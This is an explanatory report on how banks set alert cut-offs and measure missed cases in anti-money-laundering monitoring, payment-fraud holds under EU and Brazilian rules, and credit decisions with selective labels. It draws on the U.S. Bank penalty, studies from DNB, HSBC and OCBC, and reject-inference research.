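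Managers also hid the caps from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor. The OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. When new officials took over the programme in 2012, their predecessors told them the regulators already knew about the bank's monitoring practices. A year later the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after the OCC's questions led its chief risk officer to hire outside lawyers.

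The bank then reviewed several past six-month periods, which produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million in transactions. Of those reports, 1,528 resulted from the suppressed alerts. The rest concerned high-risk customers and money transfers that the bank had failed to monitor properly. FinCEN notes that a review of the whole period would have found many more.

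The estimates of what the bank missed depend heavily on where it looked.

| What was reviewed | Share that looked suspicious |
|---|---|
| Below-threshold tests, average over a year | 50% led to a report |
| Consultant's sample of 68 accounts below the query limits | 38% had no reasonable explanation |
| Consultant's sample of 97 accounts below Security Blanket's limits | 22% had no reasonable explanation |
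| All look-back alerts | About 9 reports per 100 alerts |

The bank's tests sampled activity just below the caps, where the riskiest unread cases were. Applying the 50 per cent rate to every suppressed alert would therefore greatly overstate the number of missed reports. But even the look-back rate was higher than the 6 per cent of alerted transactions that DNB reported in the Norwegian sample, although the two banks counted differently.

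FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million in February 2018. The OCC imposed $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to settle criminal charges. These sums overlap, because FinCEN counted the parent's payment towards its own penalty and required only $70 million more. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate.

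### Where risk ranking becomes suppression

U.S. Bank ranked accounts by risk, and Security Blanket raised alerts on those with the highest scores. The fault was that the bank fixed the number of alerts instead of the score that triggered them. Suppose a bank raises alerts on its 500 highest-scoring accounts each month, and the lowest of those scores 80. If the bank doubles in size with the same mix of customers, about 1,000 accounts will score 80 or more, but only 500 will raise alerts. The rest will be as risky as accounts the bank used to investigate. With a fixed cut-off of 80, the bank would have had about 1,000 alerts, and managers would have seen that they needed more investigators.

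A bank can defend its ranking more easily if it bases the cut-off on risk, keeps testing below it, changes the cut-off or hires staff when the tests find too much suspicious activity, and is open with its supervisor. U.S. Bank did none of these things, and FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered capping alerts based on staffing to be reckless.

Neither the penalty assessment nor the complaint states how many missed reports a bank may accept. If 50 per cent of the alerts just below the cut-off would lead to reports, the bank is clearly missing too many, but missing none would require analysts to read alerts on a vast number of innocent customers. At 3 per cent, analysts would read about 33 more alerts for each extra report, and a bank and its supervisor could reasonably disagree about whether that was worthwhile.

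Staff numbers also influence cut-offs at banks not accused of suppressing alerts. Zhang and colleagues say that OCBC's cut-off reduces tens of thousands of scored cases to a number its analysts can handle. This is easier to defend when the model adds to a bank's other monitoring, because limiting an extra search leaves the existing checks in place. If a bank retired its old rules and relied on such a model alone, the size of its team would again determine which suspicious accounts went unreviewed.

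### Fewer checks at DNB

A fall in alerts can mean that a bank has less crime to detect. One digital bank in HKMA's report compares the photographs that new customers submit with images from known mule accounts. Shared backgrounds and objects, such as similar furniture, once pointed to organised activity across more than 200 accounts. The bank's monitoring alerts fell by 25 per cent, largely because it was turning criminals away before they could open an account. U.S. Bank's alerts fell because of a cap, so the number of alerts alone is a poor measure of how much crime a bank is missing.

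The DNB study does report what its model would have missed, at least among transactions the bank had reported. Jullum and colleagues trained the model on data from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on the next six months. The test sample contained 4,967 transactions, about half of which had raised alerts. Starting with the highest scores, investigators would have had to check about 1,565 transactions to find 95 per cent of the 147 reported ones. That is 36 per cent fewer than the roughly 2,430 checks that make up 95 per cent of the alerts DNB investigated. For finding 80 per cent of the reported transactions, the reduction was 51 per cent.

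A cut-off that finds 95 per cent of the reports misses about seven of them, and one that finds 80 per cent misses about 29. This matters little if the score only orders the queue, because analysts will reach those transactions later, but a bank that closed everything below the cut-off would miss them.

The study could not measure missed crime in general. Nobody had investigated the ordinary transactions in the sample, so the study counted a high score for one of them as a mistake even if the transaction really was laundering. The model may be better than its results suggest, or it may miss the same crimes that DNB's rules missed.

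### HSBC's system

HSBC and Google developed a system called Dynamic Risk Assessment, which detects suspicious customers itself instead of ranking alerts generated by rules. It went live in Britain in 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore in 2022, according to *HSBC*, a profile by the research firm Celent (Katkov, 2023). Every month in Britain, it analyses two years of activity, covering 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts.

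The system finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60 per cent fewer false positive cases, according to HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, gives similar figures and notes that HSBC measured them. But an account published by Google Cloud describes the 60 per cent as a cut in all alerts, not just false positives.

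Suppose the old system raised 1,000 alerts, of which 50 were productive, and the new one finds 100 productive cases. If false positives fall by 60 per cent, from 950 to 380, the bank has 480 alerts, about 21 per cent of them productive. If all alerts fall by 60 per cent, the bank has 400, 25 per cent of them productive. Both would be large improvements, but a bank planning its staffing would want to know which figure was right.

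The figures may also be old. Google Cloud (2023) reported the two-to-four-times increase in June 2023, and HKMA gave the same range in June 2026 for an unnamed global bank whose system has the same name. HSBC's head of financial crime risk models said in October 2025 that the bank was finding more than twice as many reportable cases as under its old rules (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

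HSBC requires the model to outperform the existing system in operational tests before each national launch. A rise in reports is better evidence for the new system than a fall in alerts, because it suggests that the old system was missing suspicious activity, but it doesn't show what the new system misses. Suppose the old system found 50 launderers and the new one finds 100, including 40 of the original 50. The total has doubled, but the bank no longer catches ten people it used to catch. HSBC's published figures don't show the overlap between the two systems or how many of the extra reports helped the police.

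### Money mules at OCBC

OCBC's model had better training labels than most. Some came from police orders to seize money in customers' accounts, and the rest came from cases analysts had investigated. The model uses about 280 facts about each customer, such as how quickly money leaves the account and whether the customer has links to people the bank has reported.

OCBC had run the system live for one month, with three full-time analysts reviewing the alerts. The analysts confirmed 89 per cent of alerts as mules, a share the bank calls the yield, compared with 61 per cent under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. The rise in confirmed mules suggests that OCBC found more crime, which a cut in alerts alone would not show.

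However, the comparison has weaknesses. The bank did not randomly assign cases to the two systems, and the old figures combine five different reports. The paper also describes analysts reviewing 100 cases a week for four weeks, which does not match the monthly total of 302. Before deciding, the analysts knew that the model had flagged each customer and could read the reasons for the flag, so some of the higher yield could reflect their trust in the model.

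Zhang and colleagues also report that the model found about 82 per cent of known mules in tests on earlier data, but that figure covers only customers whom analysts had reviewed. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts read about 100. If it scored 25,000 and 1 per cent of the unread cases were mules, analysts would still find 89 mules in the 100 cases they read, but the bank would miss 249 and catch only about 26 per cent of the total. OCBC could estimate how many mules it misses by having analysts review a random sample of low-scoring customers.

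### How a high yield can hide missed crime

Simulated data can show how many crimes a system misses, because the researchers know which transactions are laundering. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, used a public dataset of 9.5 million simulated transactions. The test period had about 1.43 million transactions, of which about 1,697 were laundering. The table compares simple rules with a single model at three cut-offs.

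| Method | Alerts | Laundering transactions caught | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of laundering caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 152,464 | 525 | 0.3% | 31% |
| Model, strict cut-off | 72 | 64 | 89% | 4% |
| Model, top 1% of scores | about 14,300 | about 236 | 1.7% | 14% |
| Model, top 5% of scores | about 71,300 | about 580 | 0.8% | 34% |

At the strict cut-off, the model had a yield of 89 per cent, the same as OCBC's, but it missed 96 per cent of the laundering. A bank that looked only at yield would have considered this the best of the four methods.

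The model was still better than the rules at ranking transactions. Reviewing the 5 per cent of transactions it scored highest would have caught more laundering than the rules did, with less than half as many alerts. Analysts could not read 71,300 alerts with so low a yield, but a bank could set a moderate cut-off and check those with middling scores quickly or by sample. Nahimana and Gaba propose a similar system with four bands, ranging from passive monitoring to urgent investigation.

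The exact percentages would differ at a real bank, where criminals adapt to the rules and mules may be easier or harder to recognise than simulated ones.

### Language models and agents

After software raises an alert, language models can help by gathering evidence, explaining what triggered the alert, or recommending what to do. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a system that does all three. It first retrieves the bank's policy, facts about the customer, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating to an investigator, and must cite a piece of evidence for each claim. Ordinary software checks that the cited evidence exists and that dates and amounts match.

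The system then tests its stated reasons by changing a fact. If it recommended escalation and cited payments to a high-risk company, it removes that link and runs the case again. The recommendation and the reasons should change. If they don't, the payments may not have been the real basis for the decision.

To see what the results would mean in practice, suppose 1,000 alerts include 100 that are truly suspicious.

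| Method | Alerts escalated | Suspicious alerts caught | Suspicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 433 | 78 | 22 |
| Language model alone | 194 | 60 | 40 |
| Model of the transaction network | 154 | 71 | 29 |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 142 | 75 | 25 |

The full system would give investigators 291 fewer escalations than the rules, but it would miss three more cases. The language model alone did worse than ordinary machine learning. It also often cited evidence that did not exist. Only 62 per cent of its citations were valid, compared with 98 per cent for the full system.

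Torres and colleagues measured missed crime only among alerts, so their test didn't measure crime that the monitoring rules failed to flag. They also used simulated alerts and wrote the policy documents themselves. Real case files are messier, and an earlier investigator's mistaken note could mislead a system that treats it as evidence.

OCBC uses a language model to turn the ten facts that most influenced each score into a short explanation. Analysts had found charts of the same information slow to read. The bank compared three models on 20 alerts, and the one it chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Common mistakes across the three models included overstating a fact's influence, sometimes tenfold. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the comparison did not test whether an explanation might make an innocent customer sound guilty. OCBC could test this by giving analysts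 a mixture of guilty and innocent cases, with explanations for a random half.

HKMA also says that case investigations at the unnamed global bank became about 50 per cent faster, and that the regional bank is testing an agent that drafts investigation reports. If reviews take half as long, the same analysts can review twice as many alerts. A bank that used the extra time to lower its cut-off or read a sample of closed alerts would probably find more crime. If it cut staff instead, it would save money but miss as much as before.

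## Exempting, holding and reviewing payments for fraud

A bank can take weeks over a money-laundering alert, but it has only seconds to decide on a card purchase or an instant transfer. Instant transfers are also hard to recover. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the paying bank cannot reverse a transfer once it has settled. In 2025, the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9 per cent of the money at stake in accepted fraud reports. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which criminals forwarded victims' money within two to four minutes of receiving it. They moved 863,000 reais through four layers of accounts in under five hours.

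### Four routes for a payment

Fraud software scores each payment, and the bank can then release it, ask the customer for more proof of identity, hold it for an analyst or block it.

Suppose a customer tries to send €900 to an account she has never paid before. If the request comes from an unfamiliar phone, a thief may have her password, and a fingerprint check on her own phone would probably stop the thief. If it comes from her usual phone just after she raised her transfer limit, a fraudster may be coaching her through the payment. She would pass any identity check, but an analyst who called her might persuade her to stop. If other banks have already reported the receiving account for fraud, the bank could block the payment without a review.

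Extra authentication requires few resources, but some customers abandon the payment when they have to find a code. A hold takes an analyst's time and delays the payment. Blocking takes no analyst time, but a mistaken block could leave an honest customer unable to pay a deposit or a bill.

### The EU exemption for low-risk payments

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments, in which customers prove their identity in at least two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) lets a payment firm skip this step for low-risk remote payments. The amount must be under a limit, the firm's recent fraud rate must be low enough, and a real-time analysis must find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location. The British version, in the FCA's handbook, has the same structure.

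The amount limit depends on the firm's fraud rate, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets out.

| Largest payment the firm may exempt | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the firm recovers the money.

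Suppose a firm handled €10 billion of remote card payments in the past 90 days, and €5 million of that was fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05 per cent, so it may exempt card payments of up to €250, for which the limit is 0.06 per cent. To exempt payments of up to €500, it would have to cut fraud to €1 million, or 0.01 per cent. If the same figures were for credit transfers, the firm could not use the exemption at all.

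If fraud rose to €7 million, the rate would be 0.07 per cent and the firm would have to tell its supervisor. A firm loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above the limit, as the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion (2017) explained when the rules were still a draft. This firm could still exempt payments of up to €100, because 0.07 per cent is below the limit for that range. It could return to the €250 range after one quarter under 0.06 per cent.

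### What the fraud rate rewards

The exemption is valuable because authentication loses sales. Suppose a €200 purchase has a 0.1 per cent chance of being fraudulent, so the expected fraud loss is 20 cents. If 2 per cent of honest customers abandon the purchase when asked for a code, and the shop would have earned €30 from the sale, authentication costs the shop about 60 cents. The shop would rather skip it, so it will prefer a payment firm whose fraud rate is low enough to allow that. This gives payment firms a commercial reason to reduce fraud.

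However, Consult Hyperion pointed out that a firm can have many small frauds and still qualify, because the rate measures value. The €5 million in the example could be 5,000 frauds of €1,000 or 100,000 frauds of €50. The rate would be the same, but the smaller frauds would affect 20 times as many payments. Fraudsters can also easily keep below a published limit.

The rate also combines authenticated and exempted payments, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed. Suppose the firm authenticated €8 billion of the payments, with €1 million of fraud, and exempted the other €2 billion, with €4 million of fraud. The exempted payments have a fraud rate of 0.2 per cent, which is above every limit in the table, but the firm still qualifies because its overall rate is 0.05 per cent. To check whether its risk analysis works, a firm should measure fraud on exempted payments separately.

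A card payment usually involves two firms, the customer's bank and the shop's payment firm. According to EBA guidance, only the firm applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the limit. A shop can therefore get more exemptions by switching to a payment firm with a lower fraud rate, and that firm has a reason to turn away shops that attract fraud.

### Fraud that authentication doesn't stop

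Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by the EBA and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). That was about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments. Fraudulent credit transfers made up €2.5 billion and card fraud €1.3 billion, according to nocash.ro's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026), but A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) puts credit transfers at €2.2 billion.

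The EBA found that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. But criminals increasingly trick customers into making the payment themselves. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) notes that these customers authenticate correctly. Asking them for another code adds little protection, so the bank has to rely on a warning, a hold or a block.

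Who bears the loss depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman who entered her bank login on a fake website, letting a thief take about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money from a negligent customer afterwards, but it has to prove the negligence.

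Customers have less protection when they make the payment themselves. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment firms in Ireland recorded in 2025. A bank that bears only a quarter of the losses has less reason to pay for analysts who could prevent them.

### Suspending payments under the new EU regulation

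The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would make banks responsible for more of these losses. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

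The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires the paying bank to check every payment for fraud before executing it. The bank must suspend a payment if it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud. An unusual payment is not enough by itself, and neither is a mismatch between the recipient's name and account number. If the bank has such reasons and lets the payment through anyway, the customer does not bear the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must prove that it followed the rule.

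For an ordinary transfer, the bank has until the end of the next business day to contact the customer and decide. For an instant transfer, it has to notify the customer of a refusal within 10 seconds. An earlier note from the Council of the EU's presidency described the suspension as the only automated step, to be followed by further information and assessment. No analyst could complete that assessment in 10 seconds, so software will in effect decide on instant transfers. A bank could refuse a doubtful instant transfer and suggest an ordinary one, which an analyst would have time to review.

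The regulation also requires banks to refund consumers who pay a fraudster posing as their own bank, if they report it promptly to the bank and the police and were not grossly negligent. The Portugal Brief explains that this does not cover a fraudster who poses as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser. Another rule delays any increase in a customer's payment limit, which gives someone under a fraudster's influence time to reconsider. The delay is four hours unless the customer has chosen otherwise.

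The low-risk exemption may change too. The EBA would have a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new standards, including rules for calculating fraud rates and for dividing fraud between the customer's bank and the shop's payment firm.

Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that, in US claims over the financial exploitation of older people, a bank's alerts and review decisions could become evidence of what it knew or suspected before it released a payment. An alert that nobody read in time could be especially damaging to the bank.

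### Holding instant payments in Brazil

Brazil gives analysts more time by letting banks hold a suspicious Pix payment for up to 30 minutes during the day and 60 minutes at night. In PixSim, however, a payment that nobody has reviewed by the end of the hold goes through.

PixSim is an open-source simulator that Zeimarani and colleagues released in September 2026 to test how banks should use this time. It generates about 36 million payments a month among 1.08 million accounts, with a fraud rate that matches accepted reports to the Brazilian recovery scheme. A model scores each payment, and a policy decides whether to release it, hold it for an analyst or block it. Learning-to-defer methods do not usually include a deadline or a decision that the bank cannot reverse.

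The simulated analysts take about seven minutes per alert on average. A team of six can therefore finish about 25 alerts in half an hour, and a daytime alert with many more than 25 ahead of it will expire. For a team of three, the limit is about 12. Expired alerts leave the queue, so a backlog like the one at Block never forms, and a manager who looked only at the queue's length could miss the problem.

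Under a policy with fixed cut-offs, 52 per cent of alerts expired when the simulated bank spread its analysts' hours evenly over the day, but only 2 per cent expired when it matched the same number of hours to the times when alerts arrived. This change also reduced the share of victims' money lost from 27 to 12 per cent, without a better model.

### Fixed cut-offs and cut-offs that follow the queue

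The table shows the share of victims' money that was lost under each policy.

| Policy | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Release every payment | 79% | 79% |
| Fixed cut-off for holds, with an hourly cap | 41% | 53% |
| Cut-off for holds that rises as the queue grows | 22% | 31% |
| Fixed cut-off for holds, and automatic blocking of the highest scores | 12% | 32% |

With six analysts, automatic blocking worked best because it stopped the most suspicious payments without using review time. With three analysts, 77 per cent of alerts under automatic blocking expired, compared with 12 per cent when the cut-off rose with the queue, and the two policies lost about the same amount. In ten simulations with four analysts, the rising cut-off did better, but ten further simulations did not confirm this. The results suggest that a short-staffed bank should adjust its cut-off to the queue,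 but they do not show at what team size it should switch.

These figures assume that every bank in the country follows the same policy. Some of the money was saved only because another bank stopped the criminals from moving it on. For a bank acting alone, the relevant figure is the share of money stopped before it left the victim's account. With six analysts, that share was 57 per cent for automatic blocking and 52 per cent for the rising cut-off. With three, it was 24 per cent for automatic blocking and 40 per cent for the rising cut-off, which supports the rising cut-off more strongly than the total losses do.

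Automatic blocking caused few of the wrongful refusals when the model was good. Over 20 days with six analysts, the policy that included it refused 404 legitimate payments, 361 of them because of analysts' decisions. With a much weaker model, which ranked a fraudulent payment above a legitimate one only 70 per cent of the time, the same policy blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that each wrongful refusal does harm worth 50 reais plus 2 per cent of the payment. On that assumption, fraud losses and wrongful refusals together cost almost eight times the value of the victims' payments, and releasing every payment would have been better.

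A surge in fraud could also overwhelm the team. When fraud was five times as common but staff and settings were unchanged, every policy stopped only 9 to 16 per cent of victims' money before it left their accounts.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than the exact loss figures. Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume how quickly and accurately analysts worked, including that analysts would stop 55 per cent of the scams and 85 per cent of the account takeovers they reviewed. The researchers also consider the loss figures optimistic, partly because simulated fraud may be easier to recognise than real fraud. The simulated recovery rate for 2025 was fairly close to the actual rate, at 9.6 per cent compared with 9.0, but for February to April 2026 the simulator predicted 11.4 per cent and the actual rate was 14.2.

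Since May 2026, Brazilian banks have also had to trace stolen money beyond the first account that receives it. The simulator projects that this could raise the recovery rate to about 24 per cent. Even so, victims would lose more than 60 per cent of their money if banks released every payment.

### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

An explanation of the model's score could help an analyst decide before a hold expires. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) tested this with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or both plus an explanation from one of three common methods.

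The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only part of that loss. The score may have led some analysts to stop looking for their own evidence.

When a bank has a deadline, the faster method could still stop more fraud. Suppose 100 fraudulent payments are on hold. Analysts working from the data alone might review 60 in time and stop 70 per cent of them, which is 42. With a score and an explanation, they might review 80 but stop only 60 per cent, which is 48. If the bank had enough staff to review all 100 in time, analysts would stop more using the data alone, 70 compared with 60.

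Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work, and found no evidence that the explanations helped. They concluded that small choices in experimental design can change the result. The more recent loan experiment by Wang and colleagues was more encouraging, because explanations made people right more often when they disagreed with the algorithm. But a loan evaluator can check a refusal against the applicant's income and repayment history. The fact that would reveal a scam, such as a phone call from a supposed police officer, may not be in the bank's data, so a fraud analyst might learn more by calling the customer than by reading an explanation of the score.

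## Measuring missed cases when outcomes are only partly seen

Because of selective labels, a lender can see which of its loans went bad but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) presents a way to compare models with human decision-makers despite this gap. In general, an institution that wants to estimate what it misses must either make assumptions about the unseen cases or spend money examining some of them.

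### What the records leave open

Let D be 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses. Let Y* be 1 if the applicant would default on a loan and 0 otherwise. The lender's records contain only

Y = D × Y*,

which is 0 for every refused applicant, whether or not they would have defaulted.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender approves 700, and 3 per cent of those, or 21 people, default. If q is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants is

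0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × q.

The records contain no information about q, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.1 per cent (if q is zero) to 32.1 per cent (if q is 100 per cent). More applications would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of applicants refused.

Comparing a model with past human decisions is also misleading if people acted on facts missing from the data. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the lender's data, but an underwriter reads their bank statements and sees that 50 of them gamble heavily. She refuses those 50, of whom 20 per cent would default, and approves the other 50, of whom 2 per cent default. A model trained on the approved loans will predict a 2 per cent risk for all 100. It appears to match the underwriter's default rate while approving twice as many people, but 11 of the 100 would actually default.

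Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) point out in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias* that testing a model only on past loans creates a different bias. They studied Prosper, a US website where groups of investors funded personal loans. The investors had funded every loan in the test, so a model that rejected some of the bad ones would automatically appear to perform better than they did.

A lender can estimate the missing outcomes exactly if its decisions depended only on recorded facts and it approved at least some applicants of every type. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions for exact estimates and otherwise obtains only a range. Fully automated lending usually meets the first condition but not the second, because nobody below the refusal cut-off gets a loan. Underwriters approve a wider mix of people, but often for reasons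 missing from the data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that even human decisions rarely cover every type, because some cases look so clear that everyone refuses them.

### How reject inference fills the gaps

Reject inference uses approved applicants, or information from other lenders, to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid.

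**Reweighting** gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If a lender approved 10 of 100 applicants in a low score range, each of the 10 counts ten times. If one defaults, the lender estimates 10 defaults among the 100. The estimate will be too low if an underwriter picked those 10 for good reasons that the data don't show. The method also has nothing to reweight in a range where the lender approved nobody.

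**Extrapolation** trains a model on approved borrowers and applies it to refused applicants. It makes the same assumption about hidden facts and also assumes that the pattern continues into score ranges where the lender has made no loans. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues note that models built from decision trees cannot extend a trend beyond the values they were trained on, whereas logistic regression can.

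**Parcelling** sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores. If 8 per cent of approved borrowers in a band default, the lender might assume 12 per cent for refused applicants and randomly label 12 of every 100 as defaulters. The higher rate accounts for risks that the score misses, but only if the lender guesses the right increase.

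**Credit-bureau outcomes** show whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. These are real outcomes, but they leave out anyone whom every lender refused. The other loan may also have been smaller or cheaper, so easier to repay. Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva (2013) reported in *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, a presentation for the credit bureau Experian, that results with bureau data varied with the share of applicants a lender refused, but that extrapolation improved the ranking of both approved and refused applicants.

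### How much reject inference gains

*Reject inference in survival analysis by augmentation* (Banasik and Crook, 2010) summarises earlier work in which reweighting, used with standard scoring models, did not improve the ranking of applicants and made the correct cut-off harder to find.

Most studies cannot settle the question because they test their methods on approved borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues had better evidence from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39 per cent of the borrowers Monedo had approved in the normal way.

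The overall default rate of 66 per cent cannot be based on the same mix of applicants as the rest of the dataset, which contains 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applications. Even if every refused applicant in that mix had defaulted, the overall rate would be only 58 per cent. Monedo historically approved just 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, so the dataset probably includes too few refusals. At those approval rates, an overall rate of 66 per cent implies that 73 to 84 per cent of refused applicants would have defaulted. Most refusals were therefore right, but roughly a fifth were missed cases, meaning applicants who would have repaid.

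The researchers trained a model with each method and used the random sample to measure defaults among the applicants each model ranked safest. The figures are averages over approval rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Default rate among those ranked safest |
|---|---|
| Count them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 25.1% |
| Label them by a cut-off on predicted risk | 24.6% |
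| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Heckman's method | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1% |

Compared with ignoring refused applicants, reweighting would prevent about 4 defaults per 1,000 loans, and the researchers' own method would prevent about 18. Their method labels only some refused applicants. It leaves out those least like approved borrowers, whose outcomes are hardest to guess, and those most like them, who add little information. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants it is most confident about, marking more as defaulters than as repayers.

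Heckman's method estimates approval and repayment together, so it can allow for hidden facts that affect both. In simulations, it did better than the researchers' method only when people overrode more than about a fifth of the software's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, but a lender that refers many applications to underwriters might exceed that share.

Sampling bias distorted testing more than training. In one simulation, a test on approved borrowers gave a default rate of about 1 per cent, when the true rate among new applicants was 21 per cent. To correct for this, the researchers include refused applicants in the test. They take each refused applicant's default probability from an earlier score, draw a random outcome with that probability, and measure the model's accuracy on all applicants. They repeat this many times and average the results. On Monedo's data, this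 reduced the typical error in estimating how well a model ranks applicants from 0.12 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their training method would add $2.97 in profit per $375 loan, and that using the better test to choose an approval rate would add $29.27. The larger figure does not fit their other results, in which the greatest gain is 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 per loan. Both estimates come from a simulation with typical US loan terms, not from Monedo's actual profits. Even if the better test added $21 per loan or somewhat less, a lender would gain more from it than from using reject inference in training.

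### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

If a lender assigns applications to underwriters at random, differences between the underwriters reveal some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version of this method contraction.

Suppose two underwriters each receive 1,000 similar applications. The lenient one approves 900, of which 72 default, and the strict one approves 800, of which 56 default. The lender then removes the 100 loans that the model rates riskiest from the lenient underwriter's 900. If 30 of those 100 defaulted, 42 defaults remain among the other 800. Together, the lenient underwriter and the model have approved as many applications as the strict underwriter, with 14 fewer defaults. The lender knows all these outcomes because it made all the loans.

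Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used a similar comparison in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to study bail decisions in New York, where cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so judges hear broadly similar cases. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13.0 percentage points higher and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. They could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points by jailing additional defendants starting with those the algorithm predicted to be riskiest.

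The comparison assumes that lenient reviewers are no better than strict ones at judging hidden facts. Suppose the lenient underwriter approves more people because she is good at finding reliable borrowers with poor scores. The model then starts from a well-chosen set of loans, and her skill makes it look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence against such a difference in skill in the bail data, but a lender would need to check for one among its own staff.

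*Leniency Designs* (2025) explains that a reviewer must affect the outcome only through the decision itself. An underwriter who also sets the interest rate breaks this condition, because higher payments may make a borrower more likely to default. Contraction also cannot show what would have happened to the 100 applicants whom even the lenient underwriter refused.

Comparing analysts can also reveal missed cases among money-laundering alerts. Suppose a bank randomly gives two analysts 1,000 alerts each. Ana's work leads to 60 suspicious activity reports and Ben's to 35. Ben's alerts probably contained about as many reportable cases as Ana's, so he missed around 25. The true number may be higher, because Ana will have missed some too.

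### Putting limits on hidden differences

A lender that cannot estimate the missing outcomes exactly can still calculate a range that depends on how large it thinks the hidden differences are. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed methods for this. In one version, the lender assumes that refused applicants are at most k times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. The highest possible default rate for applicants of that type is then

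rate among approved × [1 + share refused × (k − 1)].

If all 1,000 applicants in the earlier example had the same recorded facts and k were 2, the highest possible rate would be 3% × 1.3, or 3.9 per cent. If the lender also assumes that refused applicants are no safer than approved ones, the range narrows from 2.1 to 32.1 per cent down to 3.0 to 3.9 per cent. With k at 3, the top of the range rises to 4.8 per cent. In practice, refused applicants usually look riskier on recorded facts too, so the lender has to calculate the range separately for each group of applicants with the same recorded facts.

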